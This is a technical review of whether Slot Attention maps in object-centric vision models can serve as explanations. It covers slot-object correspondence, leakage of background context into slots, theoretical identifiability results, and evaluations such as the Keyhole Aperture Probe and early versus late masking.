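The score usually quoted for Slot Attention, an FG-ARI of 98.8 on CLEVR6, is for decoder masks, as Locatello and colleagues state. Their score for attention maps comes from the property-prediction experiment, which used CLEVR10, a set of rendered scenes with three to ten objects.

The model had ten slots. A small network, shared by all slots, predicted an object's shape, material, colour, size and position, along with a score for whether the slot held an object. Because neither the slots nor the labels have a fixed order, training first found the best pairing of slots with labelled objects and then penalised the remaining errors. The attention maps reached an ARI of 78.0 without any training on outlines, although the model did have some information about location because the labels included each object's coordinates.

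The difference between 78.0 and 98.8 does not show that decoder masks are better, because the property-prediction experiment used more crowded scenes and a different training task, and the team scored its maps on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The 78.0 figure is more relevant for explaining predictions because it comes from the maps of a model that makes predictions from its slots.

### A partition, not a ranking

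Krimmel and colleagues interpret a patch's shares as the probabilities that the patch belongs to each slot. These probabilities add up to one for every patch, so adding the attention maps of all the slots would give a uniform white image, in which a patch of blank wall is as bright as a patch of the bird. If the wall covered more patches than the bird, it would receive more total attention.

The attention maps divide the image among the slots but do not rank its parts by importance. A value near one means that the patch went to that slot rather than another, whether or not it mattered to the output.

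A high value does not even require a good match between patch and slot. Adding the same number c to all of a patch's scores leaves its shares unchanged, because the factor exp(c) cancels:

exp(Mᵢⱼ + c) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ + c) = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

A patch's attention shares depend only on the differences between its scores for the slots, so a patch that matches every slot poorly can still be assigned almost entirely to one of them. With two slots, scores of 10 and 5 give shares of 0.993 and 0.007, and so do scores of −5 and −10.

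When seven slots share a plain background evenly, as they usually did in the 2020 model, each gets about 0.14 of every background patch, so the background looks dark in all seven maps. Locatello and colleagues also trained five 11-slot models that differed only in their random seeds. One of these models put the background in its own slot, where it would look bright.

Krimmel and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the normalisation in models also trained with 11 slots on CLEVR6. Only one of the three models with the original weighted average gave the background its own slot, compared with all three with the scaled sum. The change did not make the background any more important to the scenes or the task.

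MESH is a partial exception because the total attention can differ between patches. The network learns these totals, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps it reduce the weight of background patches. A low total could then indicate that the network makes little use of a patch.

The update weights are closer to a ranking because they order the patches by their weight in a slot's average, but this ranking applies only within that slot. A patch's contribution also depends on the size of its value vector, and the classifier may make little use of the slot. In the model of Colamonaco and colleagues, for example, a separate network estimates the probability that each slot holds an object and multiplies the slot by that probability before classifying it. A slot can therefore have a bright attention map and almost no effect on the class predicted from it. Slots whose attention covered several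 regions tended to get low probabilities, but the map does not show the probability.

### What the last map leaves out

Papers usually show the attention map from the last round. The module computes this map using the slots from the previous round, before updating them. With three rounds, the map shows how the second-round slots divided the image. The final slots would divide it slightly differently if the module ran again.

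The finished slots also contain material from earlier rounds. Leaving out the residual network, the gated recurrent unit updates a slot as follows:

new slot = (1 − z) ⊙ old slot + z ⊙ candidate

Here z is the list of gate values, and the unit computes the candidate from the old slot and the latest average. Suppose every gate value is 0.5 and each candidate depends only on the latest average. After three rounds, half of the slot comes from the third round, a quarter from the second, an eighth from the first, and the remaining eighth from the random starting vector. In a trained model, the gate values differ between the numbers in a slot and between images, so the last round's share could be much larger or smaller.

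This matters because the first map still mixes parts of several objects. If the gull's slot takes in some of the branch in the first round, part of that content can remain after the branch has disappeared from the slot's map. Joy and colleagues' simplified module avoids this problem because it has no gated unit. Each new average replaces the old slot completely, so the update weights from the last round fully describe how the finished slot combines the patches. Locatello and colleagues found that a learned update worked noticeably better than replacement, so most models retain some content from earlier rounds.

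The amount the maps improve between rounds also varies. In *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation*, the last attention map matched the objects better than the first in 90 percent of cases. The team therefore trained the first map to imitate the last. Adding this step to their otherwise complete model raised FG-ARI on COCO from 41.8 to 42.7.

The same study gives some evidence that early competition has lasting effects. When a model has more slots than the scene has objects, the spare slots take parts of objects away from the others. Earlier methods removed the spare slots at the end, but the team found that the remaining slots still represented their objects poorly. Running another round with only those slots raised the accuracy of a small classifier trained on them from 0.68 to 0.70. The gain is small, but it suggests that the remaining slots had not fully recovered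 from competing with the removed ones.

On crowded scenes in the property-prediction experiment, extra rounds seemed to sharpen the maps, and the predicted properties usually became more accurate. The predicted positions sometimes became less accurate, however, so a sharper map can accompany a worse prediction. Locatello and colleagues did not find the drop in accuracy surprising, because training had penalised errors only after the third round.

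### What a reader can infer from the maps

The attention maps of all the slots together show how the module grouped the patches in that round. A slot has merged two sheep if its map is bright over both, and the module has split a sheep that is bright in two maps. A single map is not enough to detect a split, because the missing half of the sheep could be in another slot or spread thinly over all of them. MESH makes splits even harder to detect, since a dark area within an object may only mean that the network gave those patches a low total attention.

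Maps from several images can also show that a model has failed to learn objects at all. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues could identify the run that produced stripes by its high reconstruction error. Zhang and colleagues later had runs with low reconstruction error in which the slots still failed to separate the objects. The attention maps showed the problem because they divided the image into regions unrelated to its content. Locatello and colleagues recommended the maps for this kind of debugging.

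Readers can usually recognise empty slots as well, but they need a rule for what counts as empty. Colamonaco and colleagues counted a slot as active if more than one percent of its pixels had an attention value above 0.1. On images of playing cards, the number of active slots differed from the number of objects by 0.50 on average for their model and by 1.16 for a MESH model without the logical rules. The same threshold would not work for an original Slot Attention model that spreads the background evenly over seven slots, because each slot would have a value of about 0.14 across the background and all seven would count as active.

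Comparisons of this kind need a common brightness scale. Suppose one slot has a share of 0.02 in every patch and another has 0.5 in every patch. On a common scale, the first map is nearly black and the second is grey, but if the display scales each map separately, they look the same. The update weights are the same, because dividing each share by the slot's total gives every patch a weight of 1/196 in both slots. An empty slot therefore passes a full-sized vector to the classifier. The property-prediction model dealt with this by learning to predict which slots held no object.

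## When a slot corresponds to an object

The argument for reading slot attention maps as explanations assumes that each slot stands for one object. Locatello and colleagues, who designed Slot Attention, did not promise this. They list among its limitations that the module "does not know about objects per-se". Only the training task steers it towards objects.

Whether slots come to correspond to objects can depend on the random seed used in training. One run on Tetrominoes cut the images into stripes, although it differed from the four successful runs only in its seed. Starting training with very small steps seemed to make such failures rarer, but the failed run had already used that technique.

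### One image, several divisions

The same image can allow more than one grouping. Suppose, for example, that an image has four patches, each described by two numbers. The first number is 2 for red and −2 for blue, and the second is 2 for the left side and −2 for the right. Each combination appears in one patch, and two slots divide the patches using the simplified rule without learned parts.

If the slots start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), slot 1 gets a 0.98 share of each red patch and a 0.02 share of each blue patch. Its average moves to (1.93, 0), and the next round divides the patches almost completely by colour. If the slots start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the same steps divide the image into a left half and a right half. Both divisions are stable, so further rounds won't turn one into the other.

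Slot Attention draws its starting slots at random, so a trained model can also divide the same photograph differently from one run to the next. Training adjusts how much each kind of difference counts when the model compares slots with patches, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. To illustrate how their model handled crowded scenes, Locatello and colleagues showed only images in which it had separated the objects after five rounds. With some starting slots, the grouping was still improving at that point.

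Separate training runs can differ even more. *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* tested DINOSAUR, the model that reconstructs DINO features, on ClevrTex, a set of rendered scenes with textured objects and backgrounds. The paper reports an average ARI of 50.7 with a standard deviation of 24.1, while FG-ARI, which ignores the background, varied by only 0.3. Evidently the runs segmented the objects similarly but differed on the background, which might appear as a single unit in one run's map and in pieces in another's.

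### Too many slots or too few

The user sets the number of slots in advance, but photographs vary in how many things they show. *QASA* (2026), a method that adapts the number to each image, allows up to 33 slots on COCO and 20 on Pascal VOC, in each case one more than the largest number of labelled regions in any image in that dataset. A model with seven slots, a common choice for such photographs, has to merge things in the busiest scenes, while a model with 33 would have far more than it needs for a picture of one bird.

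Spare slots often take over parts of objects. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph in which a model with a fixed number of slots splits a train into several pieces. The reconstruction loss does not discourage this, and the split may even reduce the error, because two slots can record more detail about a train than one can. A penalty on the number of active slots could discourage such splits, but *RICOLA* (2026), which groups moving parts in 3D data, warns that this kind of penalty can conflict with reconstruction and lead to degenerate groupings.

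Locatello and colleagues found their model fairly robust to the number of slots on simple scenes. Training with 11 slots instead of seven on CLEVR6 made object discovery slightly worse, and may have helped property prediction. They suggested using a rough upper limit on the number of objects. That limit is easier to choose for scenes with at most six plain solids than for photographs, where the number of objects varies widely and the objects have parts.

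### Colour, texture and parts

Colour is a good guide to objects when every object has one colour. Locatello and colleagues tested a version of Multi-dSprites with white shapes on a black background, so the model had to rely on shape alone. FG-ARI was 69.4, compared with 91.3 on the coloured version. The model still did better than chance, but where two white shapes overlap, no change of colour marks the boundary.

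Textures cause the opposite problem, since they add boundaries inside things. Locatello and colleagues expected their model to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds, as IODINE does, because the two models share a decoder and reconstruction loss. Tian, Yang and colleagues argue in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) that colour or texture differences within a background can be more prominent than the objects in front of it. The model then uses its slots for regions of the background and misses the foreground. In the picture of the gull in a bamboo forest, for example, the slots might separate bright stems from dark gaps and group the gull with some pale leaves.

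Other mismatches arise because people have no single standard for what counts as an object. A rider on a horse could be one thing or two, and the saddle could be a third. The right choice depends on the purpose: a system that recognises sports might do well with one slot for horse and rider, while a system that counts people needs a separate slot for the rider. COCO's annotators outlined people and horses separately but did not outline the horse's legs, so a model that follows some other sensible division loses points. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a grouping is arbitrary, but a viewer who uses the slots as an explanation still needs to know which division the model used.

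### Better features, and where they lead

In 2022, DINOSAUR addressed the problem of colour and texture by reconstructing DINO features, which can be similar for a bird's head and wing even if their colours differ. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) lists the instance and class mBO of the original Slot Attention, DINOSAUR and SPOT on photographs.

| Model | VOC, instance | VOC, class | COCO, instance | COCO, class |
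|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention (2020) | 24.6 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| DINOSAUR | 44.0 | 51.2 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| SPOT | 48.3 | 55.6 | 35.0 | 44.7 |

Changing the features brought most of the improvement, but it also widened the gap between class mBO and instance mBO, from 0.3 points to 7.2 on VOC and from 2.0 to 6.5 on COCO. One likely reason is that DINO features are similar for objects of the same kind. Two adjacent sheep then look like one region, which raises class mBO and lowers instance mBO. If so, some of these slots correspond more closely to a class, such as sheep, than to an individual object.

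More recent models, such as the one by Bock and colleagues, have raised the scores further, and FT-DINOSAUR, which also adjusts the encoder during training, reaches 36.1 in instance mBO on COCO. These scores are still modest and below those of dedicated segmentation models. Two regions of equal size with an intersection over union of 0.36 share about 53 percent of their area. So for a typical object in a COCO photograph, even the best-fitting slot may miss a large part of the object or include a lot of something else.

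### Removing and merging slots

Several methods try to correct the number of slots instead of the features. The simplest one discards empty slots after training. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) removes any slot whose average attention is close to zero, so later parts of the network process only the slots used for that image. This works only if empty slots receive almost no attention, which isn't the case in a model that spreads the background over all its slots.

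*MetaSlot* looks for duplicates rather than empty slots. It keeps a codebook of 512 prototypes, which are typical slot vectors learned from the whole dataset. For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Slot Attention runs as usual from random starting slots.
2. The model finds the nearest prototype for each resulting slot.
3. If several slots have the same nearest prototype, the model keeps only one of them.
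4. Slot Attention runs again, starting from the prototypes that remain.

During the second run, the model adds random noise to the features and reduces it to zero over the rounds. The noise helps the slots move away from a poor starting point. During training, each prototype shifts slightly towards the average of the final slots nearest to it.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of forming slots on COCO, using the same encoder and decoder. Instance mBO was 27.7 for ordinary Slot Attention, 28.3 for Jia and colleagues' version with learned starting slots, and 29.5 for *MetaSlot*. Without duplicate removal, *MetaSlot* scored 28.5, so that step accounted for much of the gain. The accuracy of a small classifier trained to name the object in each slot also rose from 33 to 36 percent.

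The prototypes often correspond to categories. In the team's examples, one prototype collects keyboards and another umbrellas. This makes the slots easier to interpret, but it also suggests a weakness in the rule that drops a slot when a prototype repeats. A prototype can repeat because two slots cover the same umbrella or because they cover two similar umbrellas. In the second case, the remaining slot may have to cover both.

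Chatzisavvas and colleagues instead use the attention maps to decide which slots belong together. If pₙ and qₙ are the shares of two slots in patch n, their overlap is

overlap = Σₙ pₙqₙ / Σₙ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ)

Overlap is measured with a version of intersection over union for attention shares between 0 and 1. The method merges the pair of slots with the highest overlap and repeats until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold that it estimates from the training data. The merged slot is an average of the two, weighted toward the slot with more total attention.

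Suppose two slots each take 0.5 of all 20 patches of a train. Their overlap is 0.33, high enough to suggest that they describe the same thing. But if one slot takes 0.95 of each patch in the front half and the other takes 0.95 of each patch in the rear half, the overlap is only 0.05. The method is therefore better suited to slots that share an object's patches than to slots that divide the patches cleanly between them.

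Adding merging to DINOSAUR after training raised instance mBO on VOC from 44.0 to 46.0, and including it in training raised the score to 47.8. Switching off the extra slots barely changed class mBO, from 51.2 to 51.15, whereas merging raised it to 55.3. The extra slots evidently held useful information about the objects that is lost when they are switched off.

*Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* recovers some of this information by removing redundant slots and running another round with the rest. Together with the paper's other changes, this gave an instance mBO of 32.8 on COCO. SPOT scored 30.2 with the same encoder, and AdaSlot, an earlier method that selects slots without another round, scored 29.4.

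The decoder can also change how many slots a model uses. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) has a decoder that uses context from the image as well as the slots. The model tended to use fewer slots than it had, which kept it from dividing the background into many pieces. On MOVi-D, a set of rendered videos, it reached an ARI of 62.7 and an mBO of 35.5 with 21 slots available. The drawback is that the slots need to contain less information, because the decoder can find an object's exact shape in the image.

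### When theory guarantees one object per slot

All these methods make a match more likely but don't guarantee one. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) derived conditions under which a model must learn one object per slot. They assume that an unknown process, the generator, produces every image from a set of true vectors, one for each object. Each vector lists its object's attributes, such as position and colour. The generator must have two properties.

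Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one object's vector. If a red cube and a blue ball stand apart, changing the ball's vector does not change the cube's pixels.

Irreducibility means that the parts of an object share information, however one divides it. To make this exact, Brady and colleagues count the independent ways in which a group of pixels can change when the object's vector changes slightly. This count is the rank of a matrix of derivatives. If S₁ and S₂ are two parts that together make up the object, irreducibility requires

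rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂)

Suppose three numbers give a cube's colour and its horizontal and vertical position. The left and right halves of the cube each depend on all three. The whole cube still depends on only those three numbers, which is fewer than 3 + 3, so the halves belong to the same object. If a ball has three numbers of its own, the cube and the ball together depend on six, so they are separate objects.

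Under this definition, whether a horse and its rider are one object or two depends on how the scenes arise. Suppose that position takes two numbers and that horse and rider have one number each for colour, so each depends on three numbers. If they always move together, they share a position, so the pair depends on only four numbers and the definition treats them as one object. If the rider can also move separately, the pair depends on six numbers, and horse and rider are two objects.

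The main theorem applies to a model trained on images of this kind. If its encoder preserves all the information in the image, so that its decoder can reverse the encoding exactly, and the decoder is itself compositional, then each slot contains all the information about one object and none about the others. The order of the slots may differ from the true order, and a slot may record the object's properties in another form, such as a different colour scale.

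The proof relies on the limited capacity of each slot. Suppose a slot with room for three numbers has to represent the left half of the cube and the left half of the ball. Each half depends on three numbers, so the slot would need six. If the model left some of this information out, it could not reconstruct the image, and if it used another slot to draw the same pixels, its decoder would not be compositional. Only the division into whole objects avoids both problems.

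The theorem does not require objects to be independent, which makes it more realistic than theories that do. Gulls may appear mostly near water, for instance, as long as every combination of properties is possible. Other conditions are harder to meet, since a gull's reflection in a lake depends on both the gull and the water, and pixels at the edge of an object that partly hides another can depend on both objects. Brady and colleagues also note that their theory does not yet cover objects made of smaller objects.

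### Spare room for a second object

The capacity argument works only if each slot has exactly as many numbers as each true vector. Slots usually have more, because nobody knows how many numbers describe a real object. Brady and colleagues tested this case.

They first confirmed the theory on artificial data with 180 small models. To measure how far a decoder is from being compositional, they used

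C = Σₙ Σₖ,ⱼ ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖ · ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖

Here ∂fₙ/∂zₖ is how strongly pixel n responds to slot k, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of different slots. C is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one slot. Models with both a low C and a low reconstruction error recovered the true objects, as the theorem predicts.

The team then trained Slot Attention and two other types of model on images of two to four simple shapes. Five properties described each shape, but each of the four slots had 16 numbers. To see what a slot contained, they trained small networks to predict each shape's properties from that slot. They took the accuracy for the shape that best matched the slot and subtracted the highest accuracy for any other shape.

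Models with lower reconstruction error and lower C again tended to separate the shapes better. But the subtracted part was above zero for every type of model, so the slots also contained information about a second shape. The properties of different shapes were independent in these images, so the networks could not have predicted one shape's properties from another's. Brady and colleagues suggest that the models use their spare capacity for this information and that the decoder presumably ignores it. If so, a decoder mask can outline one shape perfectly even when its slot also contains information about another.

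If the gull's slot also contains numbers that describe the bamboo, a classifier can learn to use them even though the decoder never did.

In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) based their guarantee on assumptions about the slots rather than the decoder's derivatives. They did this because enforcing a low C during training requires at least 125 gigabytes of memory for a convolutional network with only 500,000 parameters and batches of 32 images.

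Their version of Slot Attention treats each slot as a bell curve with a mean, a spread and a weight. The weight is the fraction of patches that belong to the slot. Krimmel and colleagues showed that ordinary Slot Attention loses this information. A patch's share in a slot is proportional to the slot's weight times the height of its curve at the patch's key. After the last round, the model can drop any slot whose weight is close to zero. The combined curves from all the training images describe the slots that the whole dataset produces.

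Kori and colleagues proved that, under this description and some conditions on the decoder, two models that fit the images equally well have essentially the same slots. Reordering one model's slots and applying the same affine transformation to each (multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector) gives the other model's slots. The result applies to decoders that let several slots influence a pixel, which Brady and colleagues' theorem excludes.

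This guarantee means that a slot's content is not an accident of one training run. People still may not call that content an object, because two models can learn the same division of an image even if no viewer would expect it. Both theorems also assume models that fit their data perfectly, which training on photographs does not achieve.

### Good masks and useful slots

If a clean mask can hide what a slot contains, researchers need to test the slots as well as the masks. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) did this by replacing the image encoder of a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about pictures, with various slot models. A small network translated the slots into the language model's input format. They trained this network on 558,000 examples, then trained it together with the language model on another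 665,000. The combined system then answered questions from standard tests without further training.

The slots held a good deal of useful information. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, a system using seven slots from DINOSAURv2 answered 63.8 percent correctly. Accuracy was 71.2 percent with the full grid of 196 feature vectors from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, and 44.7 percent with random noise in place of the image.

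Mask quality predicted answer quality poorly. The next table compares four models that all use DINOv2. The mask score is the average intersection over union on COCO when each slot can match only one object. In SugarCrepe, a model chooses which of two nearly identical captions fits a picture.

| Model | Mask score | VQAv2 accuracy | SugarCrepe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
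| mFRESA | 30.6 | 65.8 | 77.2 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 27.3 | 63.8 | 76.0 |
| StableLSD | 24.5 | 62.1 | 72.9 |

FT-DINOSAUR has the best masks of the four models but the lowest VQAv2 accuracy. The rank correlation between mask score and accuracy is −0.2, but four models are too few to establish a general rule. The correlation is negative only because of FT-DINOSAUR, since the other three models rank in the same order on both measures. In a comparison of eight models on another set of questions, the correlation was 0.35 with one language model and 0.50 with another. Better masks may help a little, but they leave much of the difference between models unexplained.

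Singh and colleagues suggest that adjusting FT-DINOSAUR's encoder on a fairly small set of photographs improved its outlines but made its features less general. This is plausible because a mask and a slot vector record different things. The mask shows where a slot's region ends, but not whether the vector records the shape of a bird's bill or only that the region is white and has feathers. Two models could draw identical outlines around a gull even if only one kept enough detail to tell it from a tern.

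A model may also answer correctly from the wrong slots. To detect this, the team developed a score that gives credit only if the answer is right and the most influential slots cover the objects the question is about. They measured a slot's influence by how much the output changes when the slot changes slightly. For a question about two objects, they measured how much the masks of the two most influential slots overlap with the objects' true outlines.

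All eight models scored low. DINOSAURv2 answered 66.3 percent of the questions correctly but scored only 11.9 out of 100, which works out to an average overlap of about 0.18 for its correct answers. The same calculation gives 0.18 to 0.22 for the other models. The low scores may partly reflect how the team measured influence, because a more elaborate method gave different values (7.9 for DINOSAURv2), although it ranked the models similarly. But when the team ignored influence and compared the models' masks with the relevant objects, the average overlap for DINOSAURv2's correct answers was about 0.49. This means the model often had a slot that roughly matched the relevant object, but its answer depended more on other slots.

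### How a mismatch misleads the viewer

An attention map has no label, so the viewer names the bright region after what they recognise in it, such as "the dog" or "the people". The explanation then becomes "the model relied on the dog", although the model only has a slot. If the slot does not correspond to the dog, that explanation can be false even when the map accurately shows how the model grouped parts of the image.

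Chatzisavvas and colleagues give an example of a DINOSAUR slot that covers two people and part of a boat. A viewer would probably describe this map as showing the people, because people stand out. If a classifier used the slot to predict "person", that would seem to confirm the description, but the boat could also have contributed to the prediction, and the map doesn't show whether it did.

Split objects can also mislead people about why a classifier made an error. In a photograph of a dog, a small classifier that read one of DINOSAUR's slots gave "sheep" a probability of 44 percent and "dog" only 18 percent. With merging, the slot covered more of the dog, and the classifier gave "dog" 67 percent and "sheep" 17 percent. Someone who saw only the first map might blame the dog's resemblance to a sheep and collect more pictures of woolly dogs. The better result with merging suggests that splitting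 the dog across slots caused at least part of the error.

Deleting a slot to test the explanation can fail for the same reason. Chatzisavvas and colleagues tried to remove objects from rendered scenes by removing their slots from SlotDiffusion, a model that generates images from slots, but parts of the objects remained because other slots also described them. If a classifier's output stays the same after such a deletion, a viewer could wrongly conclude that the object did not matter, when the remaining slots still gave the classifier information about it.

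## What a slot contains from outside its map

Even if a slot stood for one object and the gull's map covered only the gull, the map would mislead a viewer if the slot also held information about the forest behind the bird. This is an example of leakage, which is information in a slot that came from outside the region its map shows. The argument for slot attention maps therefore needs its second premise, that a slot's map shows where the slot's content came from.

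Information from outside a slot's map can leak into the slot in two ways. The encoder mixes information between patches before Slot Attention runs, so the feature vectors over the gull may already describe the forest. The attention weights are also never exactly zero, so the slot averages in a little of every forest patch. Aniraj and colleagues identify the same two flaws in attention-based image classifiers generally.

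### Faint weights add up

Take an image of 196 patches with an object that covers 10 of them. The object's slot has a share of 0.9 in each of those 10 patches and 0.02 in each of the other 186. The shares add up to 9 inside the object and 3.72 outside it, so the fraction of the slot's average that comes from outside is

3.72 / (9 + 3.72) = 0.29

A value of 0.02 looks black in a grayscale map, so a viewer would see only the object, even though 29 percent of the slot's average came from outside it. Each outside share would have to fall below about 0.0005 to bring that figure under one percent.

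The result depends heavily on the object's size. With the same shares, patches outside the object would contribute 8 percent of the slot's average for an object of 40 patches, but 59 percent for an object of three. Small objects can therefore have the most contaminated slots even when their maps look as clean as those of large objects.

The information that leaks in this way is mostly about the whole scene. Averaging over 186 patches blurs the details of each patch but keeps whatever the patches have in common. Suppose one number in the value vectors is 1 for forest, −1 for water and 0 for birds. The average for the gull's slot is then 0.29 in front of a forest and −0.29 in front of a lake, so a classifier can tell the two backgrounds apart from the sign alone. The gated unit and the residual network transform the average before a classifier receives it, but neither has a mechanism for removing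 the background.

Sharper weights reduce this kind of leakage. MESH, for example, pushes most weights close to zero. But a slot with perfectly sharp weights would still average feature vectors that the encoder computed from the whole image.

### The claim that competition keeps the scene out

Li, Chapin and colleagues (July 2026) argue in *More Structure, Not More Capacity* that Slot Attention protects against this problem. They trained a controller for a simulated robot arm to pick up a red cube and place it at a target by imitating 1,000 expert demonstrations. They changed only the frozen image encoder that supplied the controller's input, then tested the controller with the cube and the target in new positions.

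The arm succeeded in 55.0 percent of test episodes with slots from SPOT and 32.6 percent with a single DINO vector for each camera image. The number of vectors does not seem to explain the difference, since using 16 patch vectors per image gave a success rate of 31.7 percent.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to competition between slots. SPOT compresses 196 patches into seven slots, and they argue that competition assigns each patch to a single slot, so no slot can draw on the whole image. The controller then cannot use scene-wide statistics, such as the look of the background, as a shortcut.

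The experiment supports the claim that slots helped this controller, but the mathematics does not fully support the explanation. Competition makes a patch's shares add up to one, but a slot can still have a small share in every patch, and the calculation above shows how much such shares can contribute. Competition also does not affect what each patch's feature vector contains. SPOT's features come from DINO, a vision transformer in which every patch can take in information from every other patch.

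The controller also receives all the slots. In one of the team's examples, the largest slot covers 122 of the 196 patches, most of which show the table. The controller gets that slot along with the one for the cube, so it has information about the table even if the cube's slot has none.

The test varied the positions of the cube and the target but not the appearance of the scene. The team reported which patches each slot covered and how the arm failed, but did not measure what the slots contained.

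An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to backgrounds. They changed the lighting and textures and added distracting objects. Controllers with slots coped with these changes much better than controllers with standard features, although slots tended to merge objects in heavy clutter. This is good evidence that slots can make a controller less dependent on the scene. But a slot could do this while still containing some of the background, so the contents of slots need to be tested separately.

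### The Keyhole Aperture Probe

Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, published such a test in November 2026. Their Keyhole Aperture Probe measures how much an object's features depend on pixels outside the object. For most of their experiments, they used COCO photographs, in which annotators have outlined the objects. The basic version works as follows:

1. Replace everything outside an object's outline with grey.
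2. Run the encoder on the altered image.
3. Average the feature vectors inside the outline to get one vector for the object.
4. Find the most similar vector in a database of about 845,000 objects, all encoded from unaltered photographs.

The answer is correct if the retrieved object belongs to the same category. Later runs of the procedure include a margin of 5 to 50 pixels around the object, and the final run uses the full image. The averaging always uses the original outline, so any change in the result must come from pixels outside the object.

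An encoder's retention is its accuracy with only the object visible divided by its accuracy with the full image. An encoder whose object features did not depend on the surroundings would have a retention of 100 percent. Across ten encoders, retention ranged from 28 to 67 percent. A large version of DINOv2 had the highest retention, with its accuracy falling from 88.2 to 59.3 percent.

This dependence can occur without self-attention. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had a retention of 66 percent, compared with 59 percent for a vision transformer of similar size. Convolutional features may be somewhat more local, but by the last layers their receptive fields also extend well beyond most objects.

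Meivar and Avidan also applied the probe to FT-DINOSAUR. They represented each object by the slot whose decoder mask covered it best, and compared this slot with an average of the same encoder's features inside the object's true outline. Without the context, the slots kept 42.5 percent of their accuracy and the averaged features kept 33.0 percent.

With only the object visible, the two methods were equally accurate. The slots kept a larger fraction of their accuracy because they were 11.5 percentage points less accurate with the full image. These figures imply that both methods scored about 17 percent on the object alone, while the slots scored about 40 percent with the full image and the averaged features about 51 percent. Slot Attention made less use of the context but did not make the object easier to recognise.

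The result is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the robotics claim. If competition kept the scene out of an object's slot, greying out the background should not have reduced the slots' accuracy by more than half. But greying it out can also change how Slot Attention groups the patches. The best-fitting slot may then cover a slightly different region, so some of the loss could come from the new grouping rather than from leakage.

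### Grey is also a background

Meivar and Avidan themselves document a more general confound in the probe. The encoder processes grey patches like any others and mixes them into the object's features, so the probe replaces one context with another and does not show what the features would be with no context.

The effect of the grey background was visible in the failures. For objects that DINOv2 retrieved correctly only with the full image, average similarity to other objects of the same category fell from 0.65 to 0.29 when grey replaced the background. That was slightly lower than their similarity to objects on plain backgrounds, which was 0.31 with the grey. The most common wrong answer, in a third of these failures, was a kite, which COCO photographs usually show against a plain background.

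Part of the lost accuracy thus comes from removing helpful context, and part from adding misleading context. If the slots retain 42.5 percent of their accuracy, the other 57.5 percent did not necessarily come from the scene. Deletion tests have the same problem because they also erase parts of an image.

As a check, the researchers pasted objects from another dataset into random real photographs. Accuracy fell for all ten encoders, and for eight of them it fell at least as much as with a grey fill. An artificial fill is therefore not the only cause of the drop. However, the new scene also enters the object's features, so it is no more neutral than grey.

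When they blurred the background instead of making it grey, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 retained 9 to 12 percentage points more of their accuracy. This gain disappeared when they shuffled the background pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the layout. The encoders evidently got useful information about the layout even from a heavily blurred scene.

The confound makes it hard to say how much an encoder relies on context, but it does little to support the second premise. In every version of the test, the object's feature vector changes even though its pixels stay the same. Any effect of the grey outside the outline on the object's features is also leakage.

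A slot can also lack information from inside its map. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) compared slots with plain averages of DINOv2 features over the same slots' masks. A small classifier named the object correctly from 49.1 percent of FT-DINOSAUR's slots and from 61.2 percent of the averages. With 64 slots instead of seven, the figures were 66.4 and 74.6 percent. A slot that simply summarized its masked region should do about as well as the average.

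For DINOSAURv2, however, both methods scored 62.8 percent, so part of FT-DINOSAUR's loss may come from its adjusted encoder rather than from Slot Attention.

### Masking before or after encoding

The most direct remedy for leakage is to remove the background before the encoder runs. If x is the image, h the encoder, g the classifier and m a mask with ones on the object and zeros elsewhere, the two options are

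late masking: y = g(h(x) ⊙ m)

early masking: y = g(h(x ⊙ m))

Late masking computes features from the whole image, then discards those outside the object using the mask downsized to the patch grid. Early masking removes the pixels outside the object before encoding. Slot Attention resembles late masking with a soft mask, because it applies its weights to features the encoder has already computed.

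*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on the 200-species bird task. The classifiers were trained on ordinary photographs, and the table gives their accuracy on misleading backgrounds with the encoder either frozen or trained along with the classifier.

| Encoder | No mask | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
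| ConvNeXt, frozen | 66.0 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| ConvNeXt, trained | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| Vision transformer, trained | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

With the frozen vision transformer, a classifier that used only the features located on the bird (late masking) did no better on misleading backgrounds than one that used the whole image. With the frozen convolutional network, late masking worked almost as well as early masking, which suggests that this network's features contained less information from elsewhere in the image.

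That advantage mostly disappeared when the convolutional network was trained on the task. Late masking then scored nearly nine points below early masking. A likely reason is that training rewards any feature that helps identify the species, including habitat information that the encoder has carried into the bird's patches. The mask cannot remove this information because it is inside the region the mask keeps.

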